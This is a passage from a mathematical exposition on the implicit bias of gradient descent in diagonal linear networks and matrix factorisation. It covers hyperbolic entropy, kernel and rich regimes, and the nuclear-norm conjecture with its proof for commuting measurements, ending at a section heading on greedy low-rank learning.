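duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ.

Write μᵢ for minus the time integral of gᵢ since the start of training. The solutions are uᵢ = α exp(2μᵢ) and vᵢ = α exp(−2μᵢ), so the product uᵢvᵢ stays at α² throughout. Subtracting the squares gives

xᵢ = α²(exp(4μᵢ) − exp(−4μᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(4μᵢ).

This parameterisation is commuting, so a potential R exists with ∇R(x) = μ. To find it, we invert the formula for xᵢ,

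∂R/∂xᵢ = ¼ arcsinh(xᵢ/(2α²)),

and integrate:

R(x) = ¼ Σᵢ [xᵢ arcsinh(xᵢ/(2α²)) − √(xᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α²].

R is the hyperbolic entropy, and if gradient flow converges to a solution, it converges to the one with the smallest R. Woodworth and colleagues prove this for every α, using the potential 4R, which has the same minimiser.

The shape of R depends on how large the coordinates of x are compared with α². For small z, arcsinh z is close to z, so for large α

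R(x) ≈ ‖x‖₂²/(16α²).

For large positive z, arcsinh z is close to ln(2z), so for small α

R(x) ≈ ½ ln(1/α) ‖x‖₁ + ¼ Σᵢ (|xᵢ| ln|xᵢ| − |xᵢ|).

Training approaches the solution of minimum Frobenius norm when the start is large, and one of minimum nuclear norm when the start is small, because the first term eventually dominates. If several solutions share the minimum nuclear norm, the second term selects the most even one. For example, if the only constraint is x₁ + x₂ = 2, every point between (2, 0) and (0, 2) has nuclear norm 2. The flow ends at (1, 1), which has rank 2, however small α is.

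### The running example at four scales

For the measurement x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so μ = (λ, 2λ) for some number λ. The solution therefore has

x₁ = 2α² sinh(4λ) and x₂ = 2α² sinh(8λ).

Since sinh(8λ) = 2 sinh(4λ) cosh(4λ), we can eliminate λ:

x₂ = 2x₁ √(1 + x₁²/(4α⁴)).

Substituting this into the constraint leaves one equation for x₁:

x₁ + 4x₁ √(1 + x₁²/(4α⁴)) = 2.

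For α = 1 the fraction under the root is x₁²/4, for α = 0.1 it is 2,500x₁², and for α = 0.01 it is 25,000,000x₁². Solving numerically gives:

| α | x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.894 | 1.200 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.894 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.957 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.995 | 1.005 |

At α = 1 the result is already very close to the minimum-Frobenius solution (0.4, 0.8), and most of the change happens between α = 1 and α = 0.1. Below α = 0.1, x₁ is approximately equal to α, because the equation for x₂ becomes x₂ ≈ x₁²/α² and x₂ is close to 1. Each tenfold reduction in α then brings the solution about ten times closer to (0, 1).

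### Kernel and rich regimes

Researchers call the behaviour at large α the kernel or lazy regime, and the behaviour at small α the rich regime. These names refer to how much training changes the model's response to the gradient.

Near any setting of its parameters, a smooth model is approximately linear in them, with the derivatives of its output with respect to the parameters acting as features. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their feature vectors. If the kernel barely changes during training, the model behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and gradient flow finds the solution nearest the start in the kernel's norm. This is called the "kernel regime" because it is a classical kernel method, and "lazy" because the parameters hardly move relative to their size.

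In our model the tangent kernel comes from the matrix JJᵀ, which is diagonal with entries

4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) = 4√(xᵢ² + 4α⁴).

At the start, every diagonal entry of JJᵀ is 8α², so the kernel is a multiple of the ordinary inner product and the corresponding norm is Euclidean. In the running example with α = 10, u₂ only has to move from 10 to 10.02 and v₂ from 10 to 9.98 to reach x₂ = 0.8, so the entry for x₂ rises by less than 0.001%. With α = 0.1, that entry grows almost fiftyfold, from 0.08 to about 3.8, while the entry for x₁ grows only about fivefold. Training has therefore made the model much more sensitive to the coordinate that the data favour. Because of this adaptation, some researchers also call the rich regime "feature learning".

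The kernel regime also occurs in models that aren't diagonal. Woodworth and colleagues build on a 2019 result by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach that applies, under some technical conditions, to any model whose output scales as a fixed power of its parameters. As the starting scale grows, training such a model approaches training with the fixed initial kernel. The rich regime has no equally general description.

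Woodworth and colleagues also looked for the transition in nonlinear networks. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and multiplied a standard random start by α. They tuned the step size separately for each α, and every run reached 100 per cent training accuracy. The test error was about 1.4 per cent for α up to 2 and about 2.4 per cent for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, with the hidden layer frozen at its random start, gave 2.7 per cent. So the large starts did little better than fixed random features, as expected in the kernel regime. The theorem about R does not apply to this experiment because it used random batches and a classification loss.

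### How small is small enough

Woodworth and colleagues give explicit values of α that guarantee a solution close to either extreme. Let m₁ be the smallest ℓ1 norm and m₂ the smallest ℓ2 norm of any solution, and let d be the number of coordinates. For 0 < ε < d, they prove:

- ‖x‖₁ is at most (1 + ε)m₁ if α is no larger than both exp(−d/(εm₁)) and (2(1 + ε)m₁)^(−(2+ε)/(2ε)).
- ‖x‖₂² is at most (1 + ε)m₂² if α is at least √(2(1 + ε)(1 + 2/ε)m₂).

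The first condition requires α to be exponentially small in d/ε, whereas the second only requires α to grow like 1/√ε. Both conditions are sufficient, but they can be much stricter than necessary. In the running example, the first guarantees a nuclear norm within 5 per cent of the minimum only when α is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, although α = 0.1 is small enough. The second guarantees the same for the squared Frobenius norm only when α is above about 8.8, although α = 1 is more than large enough.

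The two approximations of R explain the asymmetry. At large α, the first correction to the squared norm has a relative size of about xᵢ²/(48α⁴), so it falls as 1/α⁴ when α grows. At small α, the relative correction to the ℓ1 norm falls only as 1/ln(1/α) when α shrinks. For example, R per unit of ℓ1 norm is about ¼(ln(1/α²) − 1) for a vector whose only nonzero entry is 1, and smaller by ⅛ ln d for a vector of d entries equal to 1/√d. This gap does not shrink with α, so it becomes unimportant only when ln(1/α²) is much larger than ln d.

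Woodworth and colleagues derive a lower bound from this comparison. If d is not too small and α is at least d^(−1/4 − 1/(8ε)), the ratio of R to the ℓ1 norm differs between these two vectors by a factor of at least 1 + ε. In 1,000 dimensions, agreement within 10 per cent therefore requires α below about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and agreement within 1 per cent requires α below about 10⁻³⁸, which is less than the smallest normal number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

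This bound asks R to match the ℓ1 norm on all vectors at once. For one fixed dataset, we only need the minimiser of R to be close to the minimiser of the ℓ1 norm, which can happen much sooner. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found the exact rate when the minimum-ℓ1 solution x* is unique. They write α for the scale of the product, which is α² here. In the present notation, the distance between x* and the solution reached by gradient flow shrinks in proportion to

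(α²)^(1−ϱ), with 0 ≤ ϱ < 1.

The number ϱ depends on the data. Suppose we move away from x* along a direction n that leaves every measurement unchanged. The coordinates that were zero in x* become nonzero and add to the ℓ1 norm, while the other coordinates may shrink and save some of it. If S is the set of nonzero coordinates of x*, then ϱ is the largest possible ratio of saving to addition:

ϱ = max over n of (−Σ_{i∈S} sign(xᵢ*) nᵢ) / Σ_{i∉S} |nᵢ|.

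If ϱ were 1, some other solution would have the same ℓ1 norm and x* would not be unique. In the running example, moving from (0, 1) to (t, 1 − t/2) adds t to the first entry and subtracts t/2 from the second, so ϱ = ½. The predicted rate is (α²)^½ = α, which matches the table.

The exponent comes from the KKT conditions, which require ∇R(x) to be orthogonal to n. For small α, each component of ∇R(x) is approximately ¼ ln(|xᵢ|/α²) with the sign of xᵢ. If x* has one nonzero coordinate of size s, and x has a second of size z, orthogonality gives ln(z/α²) ≈ ϱ ln(s/α²), so z ≈ s^ϱ(α²)^(1−ϱ). The full proof handles many coordinates and gives matching upper and lower bounds on the rate. Earlier work had bounded the error by a multiple of 1/ln(1/α), or by a power of α with an unspecified exponent.

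So for fixed data the required α is a power of the desired accuracy, and the exponent can be very large. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires α of about 0.1 when ϱ = 0.5 and about 10⁻¹⁰ when ϱ = 0.95. Matt and Stöger's simulations suggest that ϱ is often close to 1 when the data are noisy. They took 60 random measurements of a vector with 300 coordinates, five of them nonzero, and added noise of 0, 3, 10 or 40 per cent of the length of the measurement vector. For each noise level they minimised the potential at scales equivalent to factors between 1 and about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Without noise, the distance to the minimum-ℓ1 solution fell quickly as α shrank. With noise it fell much more slowly, because the minimum-ℓ1 solution then has to fit the noise exactly and so has many more nonzero coordinates, which gives more ways to lower the potential by moving away from it.

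### What the scale does to prediction

Whether a small α helps depends on the vector we want to recover. Woodworth and colleagues studied a case that suits the ℓ1 norm. They drew N inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Each label was the inner product of its input with a fixed vector, plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.01. The vector had r nonzero coordinates, all equal to 1/√r. When N is no larger than d, gradient flow generally fits every label exactly, including the noise, at any α.

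The minimum-ℓ1 solution predicts well once N is of order r log d, whereas the minimum-ℓ2 solution needs N of order d. The latter needs more samples because, without noise, it is the projection of the true vector onto the span of the inputs. For random inputs, that projection keeps on average only N/d of the vector's squared length, so with 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions it loses about 90 per cent.

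For each N, Woodworth and colleagues then found the largest α for which the error on new data was at most 0.025. Since the true vector has length 1, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 1. When N was close to the minimum that the ℓ1 solution needs, α had to be extremely small. With only slightly more samples, a much larger α was enough, so extra data can replace some of the reduction in scale. If the true vector instead had many coordinates of similar size, the ℓ1 preference would not bring this advantage.

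### Starting shape

So far every coordinate has started at the same scale. Suppose instead that uᵢ and vᵢ both start at αwᵢ, for fixed positive numbers wᵢ. The solution of the flow is the same except that αwᵢ replaces α in coordinate i, so the large-α approximation becomes

R(x) ≈ (1/(16α²)) Σᵢ xᵢ²/wᵢ².

This is a weighted squared ℓ2 norm, in which a coordinate with a larger start is penalised less. In the running example, w = (2, 1) moves the large-α solution from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5). As α goes to 0, this effect disappears because each wᵢ only adds a constant to ln(1/α), and Woodworth and colleagues point out that the limit is the plain ℓ1 norm for every fixed w. The shape still matters at finite α. With w = (2, 1) and α = 0.01, x is about (0.040, 0.980), roughly four times as far from (0, 1) as with equal starts.

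This holds only if the ratios between the coordinates' starting values stay fixed. If the first coordinate starts at α and the second at α³, the formula for R gives weights proportional to ln(1/α) and 3 ln(1/α). The limit then minimises |x₁| + 3|x₂|, and the solution of the running example is (2, 0) instead of (0, 1). Both solutions have rank 1, but (2, 0) has twice the nuclear norm.

*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) also allows the two factors within a coordinate to differ. Each coordinate is the difference of two products, and both products start with the same factors, p and q, so x again starts at zero. The potential is still a hyperbolic entropy, but p² + q² now determines its scale in each coordinate. When these sums are large, the limit is an ℓ2 norm with each squared coordinate divided by its p² + q², and when they all go to zero,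 the limit is the ℓ1 norm. A rich start therefore requires both factors to be small, since the product pq can be small while one factor is large.

A weighted ℓ1 norm can also come from the parameterisation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, study models in which each xᵢ is a function of its own parameters, with a saddle point at zero. Under conditions on these functions and on the data, they prove that gradient flow from a vanishing start minimises Σᵢ (aᵢxᵢ⁺ + bᵢxᵢ⁻), where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of xᵢ. The weight aᵢ is 1 over the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of xᵢ at zero, and bᵢ is 1 over the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue. For xᵢ = cᵢ(uᵢ² − vᵢ²), both weights are 1/(2cᵢ). Setting c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 1 in the running example gives (2, 0) a smaller weighted norm than (0, 1),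 so rescaling one output coordinate changes which solution gradient flow reaches from a vanishing start.

### Waiting near zero

A small starting scale also slows training, because u = v = 0 is a saddle point and the gradient has little effect on x near it. A factor of 8α² scales this effect at the start.

Since x = 2α² sinh(4μ), a coordinate xᵢ is negligible while |μᵢ| is well below ½ ln(1/α) and reaches ordinary size when |μᵢ| gets there. In the running example with the usual loss, the gradient near x = 0 is about (−2, −4), so μ₂ grows at rate 4 and reaches this threshold at time ⅛ ln(1/α). That is about 0.29 for α = 0.1, 0.58 for α = 0.01 and 1.7 for α = 10⁻⁶. At that time μ₁ is only halfway to the threshold, so x₁ is about α. Then x₂ grows rapidly towards 1, the gradient vanishes, and x₁ stays where it is.

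With more measurements, the coordinates generally grow one after another. Zhao and colleagues prove this for their broader class of models, extending a 2023 result by Pesme and Flammarion. For x = u² − v² with equal starts, the process in the limit of small α is:

1. Every coordinate is zero while its |μᵢ| stays below the threshold.
2. When one coordinate reaches the threshold, it becomes free to grow with the sign of its μᵢ.
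3. The free coordinates quickly settle at the best fit to the data that respects their signs.
4. The remaining error keeps changing the other μᵢ until another coordinate reaches the threshold.

When the fit is exact, the process stops, and μᵢ divided by the threshold equals the sign of xᵢ for every nonzero coordinate and lies between −1 and 1 for the others. Since μ is a combination of the measurement vectors, these are the KKT conditions for minimum ℓ1 norm. The loss barely changes during each wait, so the training curve has long plateaus with sudden drops between them.

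The waits grow only logarithmically as α shrinks, so a moderately small start is practical in this model. The extremely small α required for high accuracy is more of a problem, because even ln(1/α) is then large and the starting values may be too small to represent accurately. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still generalises well. With finite step sizes, α alone does not determine the bias. *Mind the Drift* (2026) restates a theorem by Even and colleagues (2023) in which an effective scale that depends on the training path replaces α.

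Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, prove that when a mirror flow on a quadratic loss starts near the boundary of its domain, plateaus and rapid transitions arise for a broad class of potentials. They also find that in the diagonal (vector) case, x jumps from one stationary point to the next, but for positive semidefinite matrices with the corresponding entropy, X keeps moving continuously while its rank stays fixed. They therefore advise caution in applying results from diagonal models to matrix factorisation.

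## Matrix factorisation when the measurements commute

The exact results so far concern vectors or, equivalently, diagonal matrices. For a full matrix X = UUᵀ, the eigenvectors can rotate during training, and in general there is no potential. The diagonal theory carries over when the measurement matrices commute, that is, when AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that in this case the solution approaches the one with minimum nuclear norm as the initialisation shrinks to zero, and they conjectured the same for every set of measurements.

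### The 2017 conjecture

Let the measurement matrices Aᵢ be symmetric and linearly independent, and let U be a square n × n matrix. Write X∞(X₀) for the matrix that gradient flow on U reaches as time goes to infinity, when X starts at X₀. In the present notation, where α is the scale of the factors, the conjecture reads:

Let X_init be any full-rank positive semidefinite matrix. If X∞(α²X_init) converges to a limit X̂ as α → 0, and X̂ fits the data exactly, then X̂ has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data.

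The order of the limits matters because, at any fixed time, X goes to zero with α. Training therefore runs to the end for each α before α is taken to zero.

The start must have full rank because gradient flow cannot increase the rank. In the running example x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, flow from diag(α², 0) can only move along the first coordinate. However small α is, it ends at (2, 0), which has nuclear norm 2, while the minimum is 1. The assumption that X̂ fits the data is milder. Gunasekar and colleagues cite earlier results that gradient flow from almost every start converges to a local minimum, and that with a square U every local minimum is global.

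They also extend the conjecture to X = UVᵀ. Stacking U on top of V gives one factor, whose product with its own transpose contains UVᵀ as an off-diagonal block. If X is n × p, this product has n + p rows, so strictly a full-rank start needs factors with at least n + p columns.

The conjecture has been proved for commuting measurements, but it is false in general. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample.

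### The proof

Let rᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ − yᵢ be the error on measurement i. The gradient of the loss is Σ rᵢAᵢ, so the factorised flow is

dX/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ(AᵢX + XAᵢ).

Let sᵢ(t) be −2 times the integral of rᵢ from time 0 to t, and write A\*(s) for the weighted sum Σ sᵢAᵢ. The solution is then

X(t) = exp(A\*(s)) X(0) exp(A\*(s)).

We can check this by differentiating, which is where we use the assumption that the Aᵢ commute. The derivative of exp(F(t)) is F′(t) exp(F(t)) if F(t) commutes with F′(t), but not in general. Both A\*(s) and its derivative are linear combinations of the Aᵢ, so they commute if the Aᵢ do.

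Commutation also gives us a common basis. Symmetric matrices that commute share an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ. Let ℓₖ be the eigenvalue of A\*(s) at vₖ, and let xₖ = vₖᵀXvₖ be the k-th diagonal entry of X in this basis. The formula for X(t) becomes

xₖ = α²cₖ exp(2ℓₖ), where cₖ = vₖᵀX_init vₖ.

Each cₖ is positive because X_init has full rank. If X_init is the identity, X stays diagonal in this basis, and the problem is the vector problem x = u² in rotated coordinates.

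We now need the optimality conditions for minimising the nuclear norm, which is the trace here. A positive semidefinite X̂ that fits the data is optimal if there are numbers νᵢ such that

- no eigenvalue of A\*(ν) exceeds 1, and
- A\*(ν)X̂ = X̂.

To find such numbers, we rescale s. For each α, take a finite time T so late that X(T) is within α of its final value, and let ν = s(T)/ln(1/α). Taking logarithms in the formula for xₖ gives the eigenvalue of A\*(ν) at vₖ:

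ℓₖ/ln(1/α) = 1 + ln(xₖ/cₖ)/(2 ln(1/α)).

As α → 0, xₖ tends to x̂ₖ, the corresponding diagonal entry of X̂. If x̂ₖ is positive, the eigenvalue tends to 1. If x̂ₖ is zero, the logarithm is eventually negative and the eigenvalue is below 1. Both conditions therefore hold in the limit.

Gunasekar and colleagues finish by taking the limit of A\*(ν) itself. A conference reviewer of Gunasekar and colleagues objected that they had not shown that ν has a limit. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, give a duality argument that does not need one. Let c(α) be the largest eigenvalue of A\*(ν), or 1 if that is larger, so that c(α) → 1. For every positive semidefinite Y that fits the data,

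c(α) tr Y ≥ ⟨A\*(ν), Y⟩ = Σᵢ νᵢyᵢ = ⟨A\*(ν), X̂⟩.

The inequality holds because c(α)I − A\*(ν) and Y are both positive semidefinite, and the inner product of two such matrices is never negative. The equalities hold because Y and X̂ both fit the data. The last expression is the sum of the x̂ₖ, each multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue of A\*(ν), so it tends to tr X̂. Hence tr Y ≥ tr X̂, which proves the theorem.

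Gunasekar and colleagues state the theorem for X_init = I, but this version of the argument uses only the diagonal entries of X in the common basis, so it holds for every full-rank initialisation. Arora and colleagues extend the theorem to two separate factors, both starting at αI. With symmetric measurements the two factors stay equal, and their product follows the path of UUᵀ at half the speed.

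### The running example in a rotated basis

A single measurement always commutes with itself, so the theorem covers every problem with one measurement. Let

A = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]] and ⟨A, X⟩ = 2.

A has eigenvalue 1 with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 and eigenvalue 2 with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2. This is the running example rotated by 45 degrees. The minimum-nuclear-norm solution has eigenvalues (0, 1) along these eigenvectors, and all four of its entries are 0.5. The minimum-Frobenius-norm solution is 0.4A, with eigenvalues (0.4, 0.8).

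If U starts at αI, then X = α² exp(2sA), with eigenvalues α²q and α²q², where q = exp(2s). The measurement requires

α²q + 2α²q² = 2,

which we can solve for q:

| α | Eigenvalues of X | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.098, 0.951) | 0.956 | 1.049 |
| 0.447 | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.894 | 1.200 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.610) | 0.991 | 1.390 |
| 10 | (1.926, 0.037) | 1.926 | 1.963 |

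A small α gives nearly the minimum nuclear norm, consistent with the theorem, but a large α does not give the minimum Frobenius norm. As α increases, the solution passes through the minimum-Frobenius-norm point (0.4, 0.8) at α = √0.2 ≈ 0.447 and then approaches (2, 0), which has the largest nuclear norm of any positive semidefinite solution.

This happens because X = UUᵀ starts at α²I, so a larger α makes the factors larger but also moves the starting point of X away from zero. At α = 1, the measurement of X starts at 3, above its target of 2, so training has to shrink X. It shrinks X faster in the direction where the measurement matrix has eigenvalue 2, which is the direction the minimum-nuclear-norm solution uses. To approach the minimum-Frobenius-norm solution, we need large factors but an X that starts at zero, as in X = UUᵀ − VVᵀ with U and V both starting at αI. With α = 1, that model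 ends at eigenvalues (0.394, 0.803), the same values as for x = u² − v².

### Mirror descent on the matrix itself

In the commuting case the factorised flow is a mirror flow, so one can ask what happens if we run mirror descent on X directly, for measurements of any kind. Wu and Rebeschini (2021) do this in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*. For positive semidefinite X they use the potential tr(X log X − X), which is the entropy potential applied to the eigenvalues. Each step is

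log Xₖ₊₁ = log Xₖ − η∇L(Xₖ),

where log is the matrix logarithm. Suppose X starts at α²I. (Wu and Rebeschini write α for this scale of the product.) They prove that if some positive semidefinite matrix fits the data and the step size is small enough, the method converges to the fitting matrix that minimises

Σᵢ [(ln(1/α²) − 1)λᵢ + λᵢ ln λᵢ],

where the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. The measurements need not commute. As α → 0 the first term dominates and the solution approaches the minimum nuclear norm. For large α the coefficient of λᵢ is negative, so in the limit the method maximises the nuclear norm, as in the last row of the table.

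The proof does not assume convergence. Each step reduces the divergence D(Y, Xₖ) by the same amount for every Y that fits the data, so whichever of these matrices was closest at the start remains closest. Each reduction is also at least a fixed positive multiple of the current loss, and the divergence cannot fall below zero, so the loss must go to zero.

The derivative of log X shows how mirror descent relates to factorised training. If X commutes with the gradient, this derivative is X⁻¹ dX/dt, which equals −4∇L(X) under the factorised flow. This is the mirror flow at four times the speed. If they do not commute, the derivative is more complicated and the two flows generally follow different paths. In that case, Wu and Rebeschini's guarantee applies to mirror descent but not to gradient descent on U.

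For commuting measurements and initialisation at α²I, their result strengthens the 2017 theorem. It gives the solution at every α and proves the convergence that Gunasekar and colleagues assumed. The limit as α → 0 also exists, and it is the matrix with the smallest Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ among those of minimum nuclear norm.

For rectangular matrices, Wu and Rebeschini apply the hyperbolic entropy with scale parameter β to the singular values and start at X = 0. The solution moves from the minimum nuclear norm at small β to the minimum Frobenius norm at large β. When the measurements are symmetric and commute, their method gives the flow of UUᵀ − VVᵀ with β = 2α².

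With a small β, the method recovers a low-rank matrix under essentially the same conditions as nuclear-norm minimisation, including from random entries in matrix completion. But the bound on the recovery error shrinks only logarithmically in β, so guaranteeing a small error may require an impractically small β. Each step also needs a singular value decomposition or a matrix exponential. In matrix completion, this takes more computation than a step of factorised descent, which needs only matrix products.

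### How little the commuting case covers

Linearly independent symmetric matrices that commute are all diagonal in one basis, so there can be at most n of them. They measure only the diagonal entries of X in that basis, and the trace depends only on those entries too. Therefore, neither the data nor the nuclear norm depends on the off-diagonal entries.

For example, suppose we know that X₁₁ = X₂₂ = 1. The flow from α²I reaches the identity, which has rank 2. The matrix whose four entries are all 1 also fits, but has rank 1. If X_init has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, the flow ends at X_init. All three solutions have nuclear norm 2, so the theorem holds, but training does not favour low rank in this problem. Arora and colleagues use a larger example of this kind in their study of products with three or more factors.

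In matrix completion, two measurements do not commute if they reveal different entries in the same row or column. A set of film ratings would meet the theorem's condition only if each user had rated at most one film and each film had at most one rating. One of the 2017 reviewers called the commuting case "not practically relevant", and *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) still describes it as the special case that Gunasekar and colleagues proved.

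We cannot extend the theorem by continuity to measurements that nearly commute. Belabbas (2020), in *On implicit regularization*, warns that a small change to one Aᵢ can take the path far from the set of matrices that satisfy the optimality conditions. Belabbas nevertheless judges the conjecture "mostly true" for typical data, but not in its strictest form.

Gunasekar and colleagues expected their result to hold beyond the commuting case they could prove. Without commutation, X(t) is still a product of exponentials around X(0), but their order matters. Pushing along A₁, then A₂, then back along each can move X in directions that no combination of the Aᵢ provides. Even two measurements are generally enough to approach any positive semidefinite matrix this way, so a general proof cannot allow arbitrary errors rᵢ(t), as the commuting proof does. But this movement is slow, because a loop with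 steps of size ε moves X by only about ε², and noticeable progress takes about 1/ε² loops. They expected the errors in real training to vary too smoothly to trace so many loops, and their numerical checks were consistent with this.

### The 2017 experiments

Gunasekar and colleagues tested the conjecture mostly on measurements that do not commute. In the main experiment they chose a 50 × 50 positive semidefinite matrix, took random measurements of it, and ran gradient descent on U. There were three settings:

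- a matrix of rank 2 with 300 measurements,
- a matrix with gradually decaying eigenvalues, also with 300 measurements,
- a matrix of rank 2 with only 25 measurements.

A symmetric 50 × 50 matrix has 1,275 free entries, so even 300 measurements leave the problem underdetermined when U is square. With ‖U‖ = 10⁻⁴ at the start and a step size of 10⁻³, the nuclear norm of the solution was almost equal to the minimum in all three settings. In the first two, descent also recovered the original matrix well. When U instead started from a factorisation of the solution found by descent on the entries of X, the result again fitted the data but reconstructed the original matrix poorly. Factorising is therefore not enough for good recovery without a small start.

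They then repeated the comparison on matrix completion, with the known entries drawn either uniformly or from a power law, using both gradient descent and a numerical solver for gradient flow. In some of these runs, the solution's nuclear norm was visibly above the minimum.

The gap of about 6 per cent on the MovieLens film ratings came from a run with factors of 943 columns, a starting norm of 10⁻³ and a step size of 10⁻². On the ten held-out ratings per user, the factorised solution had an error of 0.263, slightly lower than the 0.288 of the minimum-nuclear-norm solution it was supposed to approximate.

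In their last experiment, Gunasekar and colleagues searched small problems systematically. A symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has six free entries, and there are 15 ways to reveal four of them. For each, they filled the four entries with every combination of ten evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which gave 150,000 problems. They discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion and solved the flow for the rest from a random start. When ‖U‖ started at 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, most solutions had nearly the minimum nuclear norm, and the researchers attributed the remaining deviations to numerical error. The agreement with the minimum was worse when ‖U‖ started at 1.

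None of these runs can settle a claim about α → 0. A gap at a small α might close at a smaller one, and close agreement does not prove that the limit is exact. The diagonal theory shows that a gap can close very slowly, because the error shrinks as a power of α and the exponent is close to zero for some data. The grid's ten values also exclude zero, and their sizes differ by at most a factor of nine, so the grid could not reveal a failure that occurs only with a larger matrix or more uneven data.

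Another limitation of the experiments with many measurements is that they cannot separate the two explanations. When there are enough measurements for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the original low-rank matrix, minimising the rank would give the same matrix. Arora and colleagues point out that the gaps in the 2017 results appeared in problems with fewer measurements, the only ones that can separate the explanations. They suspect that a measure of rank would have shown that factorised descent found lower-rank matrices than nuclear-norm minimisation did.

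Wu and Rebeschini compared factorised descent and mirror descent more directly, using random measurements of 50 × 50 matrices of rank 5. Both methods had the same starting X, a multiple of the identity between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻¹⁰. They also computed the effective rank, a smooth count of the significant singular values, defined as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. With 750 measurements, the two methods gave similar results at every starting scale, even though the measurements did not commute. With 250 measurements, too few for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the matrix, factorised descent reached a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than mirror descent once the starting multiple was below 10⁻³. Mirror descent provably approaches the minimum nuclear norm as the starting multiple shrinks, so a small start alone does not explain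 why factorised descent stayed above that minimum.

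## General matrix factorisation: where the nuclear-norm account fails

Factorised descent and mirror descent with the entropy potential follow the same path as long as X commutes with the gradient. Otherwise the eigenvectors of X rotate during training, and the two methods rotate them at different speeds, which is enough to change the solution they reach.

### Two ways to average eigenvalues

Let X be positive definite with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let Gᵢⱼ be the entries of ∇L(X) in a basis of eigenvectors of X. As before, the velocity of X for X = UUᵀ has entries

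dXᵢⱼ/dt = −4 · ½(λᵢ + λⱼ) · Gᵢⱼ.

The flow multiplies each entry of the gradient by the arithmetic mean of two eigenvalues.

Now take the mirror flow with potential ¼ tr(X log X − X), known as the von Neumann entropy potential. Its gradient is ¼ log X, so W = log X satisfies dW/dt = −4∇L(X). To find the velocity of X = exp(W), we need the derivative of the matrix exponential:

dX = ∫₀¹ exp(sW) dW exp((1 − s)W) ds.

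In the eigenbasis, exp(sW) is diagonal with entries λᵢˢ. The integral of λᵢˢλⱼ^(1−s) from 0 to 1 then gives

dXᵢⱼ/dt = −4 · (λᵢ − λⱼ)/(ln λᵢ − ln λⱼ) · Gᵢⱼ.

The fraction is the logarithmic mean of λᵢ and λⱼ, which we take to be λᵢ when they are equal. The two flows agree on the diagonal, where both means equal λᵢ, but differ wherever the gradient has a nonzero (i, j) entry with λᵢ ≠ λⱼ. For eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.505 and the logarithmic mean is 0.215. As the smaller eigenvalue shrinks to zero, the arithmetic mean tends to 0.5 while the logarithmic mean tends to zero. Off-diagonal entries of the velocity rotate the eigenvectors, so the factorised flow rotates them faster.

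### Why no other potential works

A symmetry argument shows that no potential produces the arithmetic mean. If we rotate X and the gradient together, the velocity of the factorised flow rotates with them. So if R(X) were a potential for this flow, R(QXQᵀ) would be one too for every orthogonal matrix Q, and so would the average of these functions over all Q. This average depends only on the eigenvalues of X. On diagonal matrices, its second derivatives would have to be 1/(4λᵢ), so it would have to be the entropy potential plus a multiple of the trace and a constant. But that potential gives the logarithmic mean off the diagonal, where the flow requires the arithmetic mean.

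Li and colleagues, who proved that commuting parameterisations give mirror flows, reach the same conclusion using Lie brackets. For X = UUᵀ, the bracket of ∇X₁₁ and ∇X₁₂ rotates the first two rows of U into each other. This rotation leaves X unchanged at some points, such as X = α²I, so they take one more bracket with ∇X₁₁, which gives 4∇X₁₂. Moving U in this direction changes X₁₂ at a rate of four times the sum of the squared lengths of the first two rows, which is zero only if both rows are zero.

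The same obstacle appears for X = UVᵀ. The entry Xᵢⱼ is the inner product of row i of U and row j of V, so two entries in the same row or column of X share parameters, and their gradient flows do not commute. The diagonal theory works because diagonal entries have no row or column in common, so their gradient flows do commute.

The corollary for UUᵀ, when n ≥ 2, is that every open set of n × r matrices U contains a starting point from which the gradient flow for some time-varying loss is not a mirror flow for any Legendre function. A single such loss, built from pushes that cancel as in the earlier argument about Lie brackets, rules out every potential.

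The corollary does not cover every initialisation and every loss. The nuclear-norm theorem still holds, for example, when the measurements commute. The corollary also leaves open whether training from a small initialisation ends at the minimum nuclear norm for ordinary fixed measurements. To settle this, we need to know where the flow goes.

### Greedy low-rank learning

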